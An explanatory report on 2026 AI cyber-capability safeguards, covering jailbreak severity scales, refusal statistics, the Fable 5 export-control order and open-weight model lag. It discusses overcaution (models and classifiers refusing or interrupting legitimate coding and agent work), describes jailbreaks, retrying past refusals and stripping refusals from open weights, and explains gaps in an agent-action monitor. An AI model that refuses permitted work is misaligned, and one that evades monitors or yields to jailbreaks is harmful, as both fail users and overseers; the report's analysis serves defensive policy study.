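Anthropic loosened its limits on searching for software flaws with Fable 5.1, released on 1 September. Fable 5's classifiers were meant to block searches for flaws that other public models could not find. Fable 5.1 lets every user search source code for flaws, as Opus 5 already did, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The Hacker News reports that requests for penetration testing, exploit-writing and searches of compiled programs still go to an Opus model.

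In July, Anthropic argued that publishing and fixing flaws helps defenders more than attackers, but that a flaw only Fable could find should not reach malicious users. Fable 5.1 is at least as good at cyber tasks as Mythos 5, so the new permission increases the concern about such flaws reaching malicious users. The permission still makes sense if writing exploits is a scarcer skill than finding flaws, as the tests suggest. Anthropic describes the permitted work as finding flaws "in your own source code", but that limit is as hard to enforce for open-source programs as it is with Claude Security. The limit protects commercial software more, because outsiders usually lack the source code.

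Anthropic widened the safety margin again because Fable 5.1 is more capable. Even so, Fable 5.1's classifiers produce fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, though still more than Opus 5's. Better classifiers can therefore reduce the burden on honest users without a looser policy.

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A narrow jailbreak gets one kind of forbidden help from a model, while a universal jailbreak works across a class of forbidden requests, so the attacker does not need a new jailbreak for each step of an attack. An attacker whose jailbreak only helps find one type of flaw still has to write the exploit, get into the network and avoid detection without the model's help.

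Anthropic adds a milder kind, the minor jailbreak, which only gets into the safety margin. One example, according to Anthropic, is a method Amazon researchers discovered in June that made Fable 5 identify several flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The researchers' report led to a US government order that took the model offline until 1 July.

Anthropic then tested other models on the same flaws. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could also find them, and all eight models it tried, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. This is good evidence that the Amazon researchers had not obtained anything dangerous from Fable 5, but weaker evidence that the technique was harmless, since somebody else might have used it to get more.

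Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often.

The company and several partners have since drafted a scale for rating jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The rating combines four scores:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
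- how easily an attacker could obtain it.

A jailbreak that adds nothing to what existing tools can do gets a 0, whatever its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell in December 2021, before any other tool could, would count as severe. The same jailbreak would get a 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. A jailbreak's rating can therefore fall because other tools improve, even if the safeguards stay the same.

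### Why nobody promises perfect resistance

Both companies expect some jailbreaks will always exist. Anthropic compares them to software flaws, which no program is entirely free of, and says jailbreaks are generally harder to find and fix. OpenAI thinks universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model based on deep learning, the method behind all of today's large models.

Testers can try only some of the practically endless ways to phrase a request. The companies could block every request that mentions security, but then nobody could use the model to write safe software. If they allow some security work, an attacker can try to disguise an attack as that work. These are good reasons to doubt that any filter will be perfect, though they don't prove that none could be.

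The companies therefore aim to make jailbreaks slow and expensive to find, so that they can detect attempts and respond before anyone uses one widely. Before Fable 5's launch, outsiders who were offered rewards for finding a universal jailbreak spent more than 1,000 hours looking and found none. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. In September, Anthropic had no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1.

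Testing for 1,000 hours without finding a jailbreak is less reassuring than it seems. If testers find jailbreaks at a steady average rate, that result is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with one every 330 hours or so. Five people working full time would put in 330 hours in less than two weeks. A skilled state group could easily manage that, although Anthropic might notice the attempts and close the accounts.

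### Astra's launch limits and its 91.5%

OpenAI was more restrictive with Astra than Anthropic was with Fable 5.1. At launch, the public version of Astra could review code for security problems and fix them, but it refused to write even a proof of concept, according to The Hacker News. OpenAI planned to loosen this restriction for verified defenders in the following weeks.

By OpenAI's own measurements, Astra with ordinary safeguards completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits and 7.4% of requests to test systems by attacking them. With the safeguards relaxed for verified defenders, it completed 92% and 76.9%, respectively. A volunteer without verified access who maintains a program and receives a report of a flaw could ask Astra to repair the code, but could rarely get it to show whether the flaw was exploitable.

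The figure that OpenAI publicised most was Astra's refusal rate on a set of cyber jailbreaks.

| Model | Jailbreak attempts refused | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57.0% | 51.9–62.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.0% | 53.9–64.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 79.8% | 75.4–83.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 87.5% | 83.8–90.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% | 88.4–94.4% |

The intervals for Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol are too far apart for chance to explain the difference. But OpenAI's automated attackers wrote the prompts specifically to defeat earlier models. Those models were bound to do badly on them, so part of the improvement may come from the choice of prompts. To partly guard against this, OpenAI included an attacker it had not used in training Astra, which supplied half of the prompts. Astra could still refuse less often when prompts are written to defeat it.

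The test also covered the model alone, without the classifiers and account checks that protect it in normal use, so an attacker would probably succeed less than 8.5% of the time against the full system.

However, an attacker can try more than once. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be

1 − 0.915^*n*

which is about 51% for eight attempts and 90% for 26. Real attempts are not independent. A request that fails once may keep failing, or the attacker may learn from each refusal and do better. OpenAI ran a separate test in which the attacker could adapt over a whole conversation and the model passed only if it resisted every attempt. Astra did better than earlier models there too.

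A high refusal rate can also come from excessive caution. GPT-6 Luna, the smallest model in its family, refused more of the jailbreaks than the more capable GPT-6 Sol, but OpenAI notes that some of Luna's high scores may reflect a tendency to also refuse legitimate requests. The refusal rate does not measure how useful the answers were when the model did not refuse. A vague explanation and a working exploit could both count as failures, although only the exploit would let someone break into a computer.

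Tests of Astra with its other safeguards switched on are more informative. Previously reported jailbreaks, and systematic variations on them, produced no successful exploits on ExploitBench. One part of OpenAI's automated search for new jailbreaks used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours, or 23 years, of computing on a single A100 chip. The searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help with exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. Much of this testing used the model's private reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules, which an outsider would not have.

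Four outside firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's own searches did find new ones, so such jailbreaks probably still exist but are hard to find.

### Interrupted agents

Before Astra's release, OpenAI warned that its safeguards might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks and work with no obvious connection to security.

OpenAI also monitors Astra for actions the user did not ask for, such as deleting data or moving private files. This monitor reads the model's reasoning and actions while the agent works, and can pause the task. In ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, the user may then be able to review the action and continue. A task that runs through the company's programming interface (API) stops instead. This puts long tasks at particular risk, because an agent left running overnight may stop after ten minutes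 without the user finding out until morning.

This monitor can slow users down without fully protecting them. It runs alongside the agent rather than approving each step first, so harm can occur before it intervenes. Some API requests also lack the information needed to link them into one conversation, so the monitor can send an alert but cannot pause the work.

### Privacy and the 30-day rule

Before June, many businesses used Claude under contracts for zero data retention, which meant that Anthropic analysed each request and then discarded it. Banks, hospitals and law firms wanted this because their records contain other people's secrets. Anthropic ended the arrangement for Fable 5 and similar models when it introduced the 30-day rule. (Ordinary consumers noticed no change, because the company already kept their conversations.)

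Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the company stores conversations with these models because some misuse, such as a state espionage campaign, becomes visible only across many requests. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can do so in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags a conversation, and a log that they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

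These limits did not satisfy many regulated companies. A company that lets a new supplier hold its data may have to notify all its customers and change their contracts, and strict rules can govern who sees legal or medical information. On 1 September, Anthropic offered these companies a different arrangement in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The customer can store the records in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems still search the records for signs of misuse, but the alerts go to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee has to read anything.

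*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) presented the change as a retreat. The Stack reported more precisely that customers must still store the data for Anthropic's systems to monitor, but can choose where. OpenAI had introduced a similar arrangement called Private Safety Processing in August.

Customer-held records should work well against a thief who has stolen an employee's login, because the customer wants to catch that person too. They work less well if the customer itself, or the employee who reads the alerts, is behind the misuse. They also give the customer more work, since, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out, the customer's own security team now has to staff the alert queue.

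The new system was not ready when Anthropic announced it, so the company gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 in the meantime. Anthropic thus temporarily gave up the ability to connect those customers' requests over time, which it had called necessary in June. It probably judged that large, regulated firms were unlikely to misuse the model deliberately, though attackers can steal their accounts.

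### The release pause of November 2026

On 30 November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disclosed that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He explained that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic also limited its own employees' use of one new model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

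The release pause lasts until the classifiers are good enough. The six-week delay applies to the start of training for Anthropic's next model, not to the release, as Johnson says. The pause covers only new models, so the public kept access to Fable 5.2, the latest version.

In June, Anthropic had called its safeguards robust enough for a general release, and in September it had found no critical jailbreak. The November decision could be consistent with both statements. A classifier that misses the same small share of attacks on a stronger model can give attackers more dangerous help with each miss, so it has to improve just to keep the risk from rising. With both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, Anthropic had responded to the model's greater ability partly by widening the safety margin, and doing so again would have blocked even more legitimate work.

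Amodei also had a broader reason. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the danger from AI depends heavily on the choices its builders make, including which safeguards they add and how they test them. He wants the industry to slow down enough to make those choices well, and hopes that competitors will copy companies that show restraint. Holding back a finished product sets a more convincing example than stating a principle, because Anthropic loses sales while its competitors remain free to release their products.

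## Government orders and proposals on cyber-capable models

Anthropic's release pause in November was voluntary. Five months earlier, the US government had used export controls to force the company to withdraw two models. It was the first time the government had restricted access to an AI model this way. The restrictions lasted less than three weeks, but the debate continues over who may keep a model off the market and under what law.

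### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave the less restricted Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders. Within three days, the government had heard about the jailbreak found by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power. It is not clear who approached whom. A briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), reports that a US company took its concerns to senior officials. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon would say only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks.

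At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. From then on, the company needed a licence to give either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for breaking the rule, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that night but kept its older models available.

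Anthropic's engineers then met officials almost every day. Over 80 security executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

Lutnick did so in two steps. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), on 26 June he dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for organisations listed in an annex to his letter. These were US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Their foreign employees could use the model too, as could Anthropic's. Other members of Project Glasswing, including the foreign ones, had to keep waiting. On 30 June, Lutnick lifted the controls on Fable 5, and users worldwide regained access the next day.

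The full terms are not public. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic had agreed to a set of security commitments. Besides blocking Amazon's technique, Anthropic made four promises:

- to let government testers try both the model and its safeguards before release, if a model materially advances abilities that matter to national security
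- to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research
- to help write a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

None of these promises concerns nationality, and foreigners regained access to Fable 5 on the same day as Americans. The government was therefore probably worried mainly about the jailbreak, and it seems to have restricted foreigners because that was the legal power it had available.

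### Two accounts of the jailbreak

The administration said that Anthropic had put a dangerous product on the market and would not withdraw it. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. David Sacks, the White House's former lead AI adviser, said that a "highly credible trusted partner" had demonstrated a jailbreak that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, and that Anthropic had refused because it "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". A senior official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" had led to the controls. Another official said that Anthropic, when called, had claimed that its chief executive was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached.

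Anthropic called the order "a misunderstanding". Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company had received only verbal evidence of a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak" that had turned up a few minor, already known flaws. The company rejected this as "cause for recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" and argued that the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that officials had first asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, without giving details. The source denied that there had been a retreat or any refusal to fix a problem, and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

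The evidence published since then, including Anthropic's tests of weaker models, favours the company on the technical point, but the favourable results come from Anthropic itself. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Fox Business reported a much more serious finding, that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the restricted model's full cyber abilities, but nobody has published evidence for it. The conflicting accounts of who refused what on that Friday come from unnamed people on both sides.

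A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 before launch and had approved its release. If so, officials reversed that decision within three days.

Some observers suspected that the order was a punishment. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in March the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous its models were. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who wrote that "if you describe your product as a munition", a government will eventually believe it. OpenAI faced a restriction two weeks later, which is some evidence that the order against Anthropic was not purely a punishment, although OpenAI received a request rather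 than an order.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

US export controls cover goods, software and "technology", which roughly means the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can also impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately by private letter, without public consultation. It has often used these "is informed" letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

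Lutnick relied on two provisions. The first lets the department set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security, a power it had never used before. The second covers items that might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second provision is an odd basis for the order, which also cut off Canadians and Britons.

An even larger difficulty is that people abroad can use a hosted model without the model itself crossing a border. When somebody in Paris types a question into Fable 5, the weights (the billions of numbers that make up the model) typically stay on servers in the United States. Only "access to capability" crosses the border, as Tech Policy Press puts it. Whether this is an export depends on exactly what the foreign user receives.

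| What the foreigner receives | Is it an export? |
|---|---|
| The model's weights | Probably, because the weights are the technology itself |
| An answer, such as the code for an exploit | Arguably, if it is information needed to develop or use a controlled item |
| The ability to put questions to the model | Doubtful under the existing rules |

Lutnick's order depended on treating the ability to ask a model questions as an export. But the Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that the department did not yet have this power.

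The government could reply that access to a model allows distillation, in which a rival developer sends the model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this to ordinary software. The rule on releasing technology to foreigners inside the country exempts compiled programs, even though an engineer can sometimes work back from a compiled program to its source code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't turn a conversation with a model into a controlled release.

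Another defence is that an answer which helps someone carry out a cyberattack might count as controlled technology, as Rozenshtein (2026) suggests in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. This fits the government's worry much better. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help to build. Under this defence, a blanket ban would make sense only if Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers, which was disputed.

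Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks the government's authority is plausible, while the Harvard essay calls it "novel and uncertain". The doubts about access seem the stronger argument, but no court has ruled on them. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from its lawyers. The department could therefore send another company the same kind of letter at any time.

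Four House members, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). They asked whether he had tested other models against the same standard, what would persuade him to lift the order, and whether he had skipped the consultation the law requires before the department controls an emerging technology.

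### Earlier controls on encryption and intrusion software

The United States has tried to control the export of software before. For much of the 1990s, it classed strong encryption as a munition, so browser makers shipped a weaker version abroad. In 1995, a French researcher broke a message protected by the weak version in eight days. Foreign programmers could write strong encryption themselves, and the government gave up most of the controls by 2000. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak version, which let attackers read traffic that was supposed to be secure.

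Export controls on hacking tools had mixed results. In 2013, the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate their export rules, added "intrusion software" to its list, mainly to stop companies selling spyware to repressive governments. The US Commerce Department's first draft rule, in 2015, was so broad that researchers feared they would need a licence to report a flaw to a foreign software maker. The member countries exempted such reports in 2017, and the US rule that followed in 2021 had wide exceptions. The controls gave governments some power over known sellers but did not end the trade. Italy, for example, withdrew the general export licence of the spyware firm Hacking Team in 2016.

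Girnus concludes that attempts to limit software exports have generally failed. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says this is because export controls work only where goods have to pass through a physical chokepoint. This explains well why controls on encryption failed, since anyone could copy the programs. It applies less well to a hosted model, because every request goes through the company's servers, which allowed Anthropic to cut off access worldwide within hours.

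A control on hosted models can therefore work very quickly. But a company that can't tell foreign users from Americans has to cut off both, and the control doesn't affect open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

### The request to limit GPT-5.6 Sol

On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly cleared Mythos 5, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol and two smaller models. At the government's request, it initially gave them only to a small group of partners. According to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026), OpenAI shared customers' names with the government, which gave feedback.

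OpenAI had not rated Sol as Critical. In tests on Firefox and Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome, the model found flaws and some building blocks of an exploit, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. The government was therefore asking for more caution than OpenAI's own framework required. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI accepted the delay as the quickest route to a general release, but objected to making such a process "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from users, cyber defenders and partners abroad.

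CAISI tested the models, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The public got access on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had approved the release. A White House official disputed this, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies".

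That may be right legally, but OpenAI was considering the request while its main competitor's best models were offline by government order, so it had good reason to think that refusing would hurt it. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, report that OpenAI limited the release under pressure from the administration.

Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab calls the result a "backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, sees an "informal" licensing system without consistent rules. Without published criteria, a company that the government treats unfairly has little to support a complaint and no obvious place to appeal.

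### What the executive order provides for

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June, ten days before Lutnick's letter. The order gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic espionage and protects government systems, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

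The agencies also had to design a voluntary arrangement in which AI developers can ask whether a model under development is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the trusted partners who get it early. The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public could wait considerably longer. Press reports often incorrectly describe the 30 days as a period before general release.

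The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a compulsory licence. The White House official cited this as a bar on mandatory licensing, but it means only that the section creates no new power to require a licence. Another clause leaves the agencies' existing legal powers intact. Lutnick claimed to be using one of those powers, so his letter did not contradict the order.

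Much of the order concerns defence. It sets up a Treasury-led clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate how they search for flaws and distribute patches. It also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate, and prosecutors to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers.

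The administration says it finished the voluntary framework on time, but has not published it. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reviewed it on 4 August. The Next Web reports that the tests and thresholds are classified, but the framework itself is only unpublished. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that in October outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or who had seen it.

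There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests secret. Developers could train their models on published questions, and hostile governments could learn which abilities worry American officials most. These reasons don't apply to the review procedure, because a company could know how long a review takes, who makes the decision and how to challenge it without seeing any test questions.

### Testing institutes and official warnings

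Neither the American nor the British testing institute has formal power to stop a release. CAISI tested GPT-5.6 and Fable 5's safeguards, but the executive order does not name CAISI. The order leaves the decision on covered models to the NSA and gives the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, a consulting role in designing the process.

The UK AI Security Institute helped search for weaknesses in Fable 5's safeguards before launch. It relies on the companies to share their models voluntarily, and Conner asks whether the unpublished framework forbids them from sharing models with foreign governments. The framework evidently hasn't stopped all such sharing, since the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

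Governments have also issued public warnings. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, did so in June, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned all organisations in December. Such warnings can persuade a hospital or a bank to patch faster, but they do not require AI laboratories to do anything.

### Who should be able to block a release

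Dario Amodei had asked for government control of releases a few days before Lutnick's letter. In a June essay that Rozenshtein quotes, he argued that officials should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a frontier model if an outside assessment found its risks unacceptable. He also wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

In November, Amodei set out a more detailed plan in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His proposed law would require frontier laboratories to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators to their offices. The government could block risky training as well as risky releases. Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development.

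Axios reported in December that Sacks had called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it, often to keep out competitors. He had made the charge before, accusing Anthropic of a strategy "based on fear-mongering". The charge has some merit, because a company worth over $900 billion can pay for assessments and host evaluators far more easily than a start-up can. This advantage would matter less if the law applied only to models above a high level of ability, since it would then mostly bind Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and a few others. The charge also concerns Anthropic's motive, and its models could be as dangerous as it says even if it would profit from the rules.

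One argument for leaving release decisions to the companies is that they know their models best and can change a safeguard within days, while a slow government review keeps a useful tool from defenders. Officials can also misjudge a technical finding, as they may have done in June, and a government with the power to block releases can use it against a company it dislikes. Ball pointed out that the June order also kept the best American models from Britain and every other ally.

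One argument for government restrictions is that a successful attack would mostly harm people who are not the laboratory's customers, while a laboratory that delays a release loses sales to one that doesn't. Anthropic and OpenAI have both held models back voluntarily, but nothing requires the next company with a similar model to do the same.

Amodei's plan would at least require an outside assessment before the government could block a model. Under the June order, Anthropic got a letter that did not explain what was wrong. Rozenshtein thinks Congress must set the standards and procedure if the government wants to switch models on and off. Just Security expects that, without broader rules, the Commerce Department may have no option but to send more private letters to single companies. Lutnick has kept that option open for Anthropic. When he cleared Mythos 5 for its first users, he reserved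 the right to "reevaluate and adjust" the licence requirements, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

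## How soon open-weight models catch up

Lutnick's order worked because Mythos 5 runs on Anthropic's servers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download and run, so nobody can cut off the model's users. Once an open-weight model matches a restricted model's offensive cyber capability, attackers can obtain that capability freely, and defenders lose the head start that the restriction gave them.

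### What a developer gives up by publishing the weights

Most of the safeguards on Fable 5 and Astra work only when users reach the model through a company. Someone who runs a downloaded copy sends the developer no requests, so the developer has nothing to log or classify and no account to ban. A model's trained refusals come with the weights, but AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that anyone who has the weights can often remove those refusals easily. The developer also can't recall the copies if it later discovers a dangerous ability.

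Testers have hardly needed to remove the models' safeguards. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused one of AISI's tasks, but testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive cyber tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it.

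The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, so many attackers would have to rent it or pay a hosting company to run the model. A hosting company could watch for misuse, but an attacker can look for one that doesn't.

### How testers measure the lag

AISI takes an open-weight model, finds the earlier closed model that performed about as well, and counts the months between their releases. In July 2026 it used 70 short tasks and The Last Ones, the simulated company network. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

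AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It considers the network result weaker evidence because it has few network ranges. A model may also stall on a range because it loses track of a long plan, not because it lacks hacking skill.

The open-weight models were also cheaper. A full-length run on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

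These results showed that open-weight models had reached the level of Opus 4.6, which could rarely write an exploit, but not that they had caught up with Mythos Preview. Later in July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested a newer Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 never gained full control in any of ExploitBench's 41 cases, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

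In June, the newsletter writer Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open-weight models had already closed the gap. The July results suggest that they had not yet closed it, at least for exploit-writing.

In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) gave a longer estimate, based on an index that combines many cyber tests. The best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mythos Preview, also from April, scored 165. Mantell and Stewart (2026) warn in *The Epoch Brief* that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

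The lag may not have grown since July. Epoch AI seems to have counted back from October, while AISI counts back from the open-weight model's release. GLM-5.3's weights probably became available around early September, so AISI's method would give a lag of five or six months, which is within the range AISI gave in July.

### Why the lag differs between tests

Open-weight models were only four months behind on general ability in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Distillation, which trains a model on a rival's answers, may be one reason they lag further behind on cyber ability. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 could have learned general skills this way but not deeper exploit skills, because Anthropic's classifiers block the answers that would teach those skills.

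This is plausible, but the lag isn't always longer in cyber. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched a December 2025 model in overall ability and a February 2026 model in cyber, so its lag was about two months shorter in cyber. Blocked answers may matter more for later models, because Anthropic's filters became much stricter with Fable 5.

The estimated lag also depends on the test. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. By that measure there was no lag, but CyberGym no longer separates the leading models well.

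A developer can also deliberately limit its model's hacking ability. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October, it said it had removed cyber-related data from the model's training while keeping general programming skills. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on the company's internal cyber test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor.

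Removing security material from a model's training data is probably harder to undo than training the model to refuse, because someone has to teach the model what it missed. But that material is easy to find, and nobody has reported how much training it would take to close a gap of less than ten points.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro against Mythos 5

Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in November. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared it with Mythos 5, Anthropic's restricted model from June, on three new cyber ranges, all better defended than The Last Ones. Both models used the same agent software and standard hacking tools, without internet access. AISI tested Mythos 5 with its safeguards switched off and K3.1 Pro as Moonshot offered it. The table uses details from Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*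 (2026).

| Range | Set-up | K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | Model starts inside a small company network with antivirus on every machine, weaker login methods disabled and signed traffic | Completed 3 of 10 attempts; average step 20 of 23 | Completed 2 of 10; average step 19 |
| Doing Life Advanced | Model starts outside with no login details and can reach one vulnerable website; the machines are patched and accounts have fewer privileges | Completed 1 of 10 | Completed none; best attempt reached step 21 of 23 |
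| Zero Energy | No planted route in | Completed none of 12 | Completed none of 12 |

The test included too few attempts to show which model is better. On Doing Life, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 7% to 65% for K3.1 Pro and about 3% to 56% for Mythos 5. The models' similar average step counts are better evidence that they are close.

K3.1 Pro refused nothing, so AISI did not need a jailbreak or a modified copy. Each successful run cost about $42, but an attacker also pays for failed runs. If failed runs cost the same, one success costs about $140 on Doing Life and $420 on the advanced version. The real figures may be higher, because a failed run can continue until it uses up its budget. AISI gave no comparable cost for Mythos 5, according to Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*.

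Neither model could match the two Astra models, which had broken into a network without a known weakness on Zero Energy. The two Doing Life networks had a planted attack route, no cloud services and nobody responding to alerts. AISI concludes that K3.1 Pro can by itself attack small networks that have basic protections. This does not show that it could defeat an alert security team.

The test also left out exploit-writing, which Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) examined in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*. They used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. One exploit could steal files from the computer of anyone who visited a web page. So within about six months of the original restriction, an open-weight model could do some of the work that had prompted it.

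### The length of the head start

The table applies each estimate of the lag to both 7 April, when Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its first partners, and 9 June, when it released Fable 5 to the public. For K3.1 Pro, the table counts the lag up to 4 November, the date by which Moonshot had promised to release the weights.

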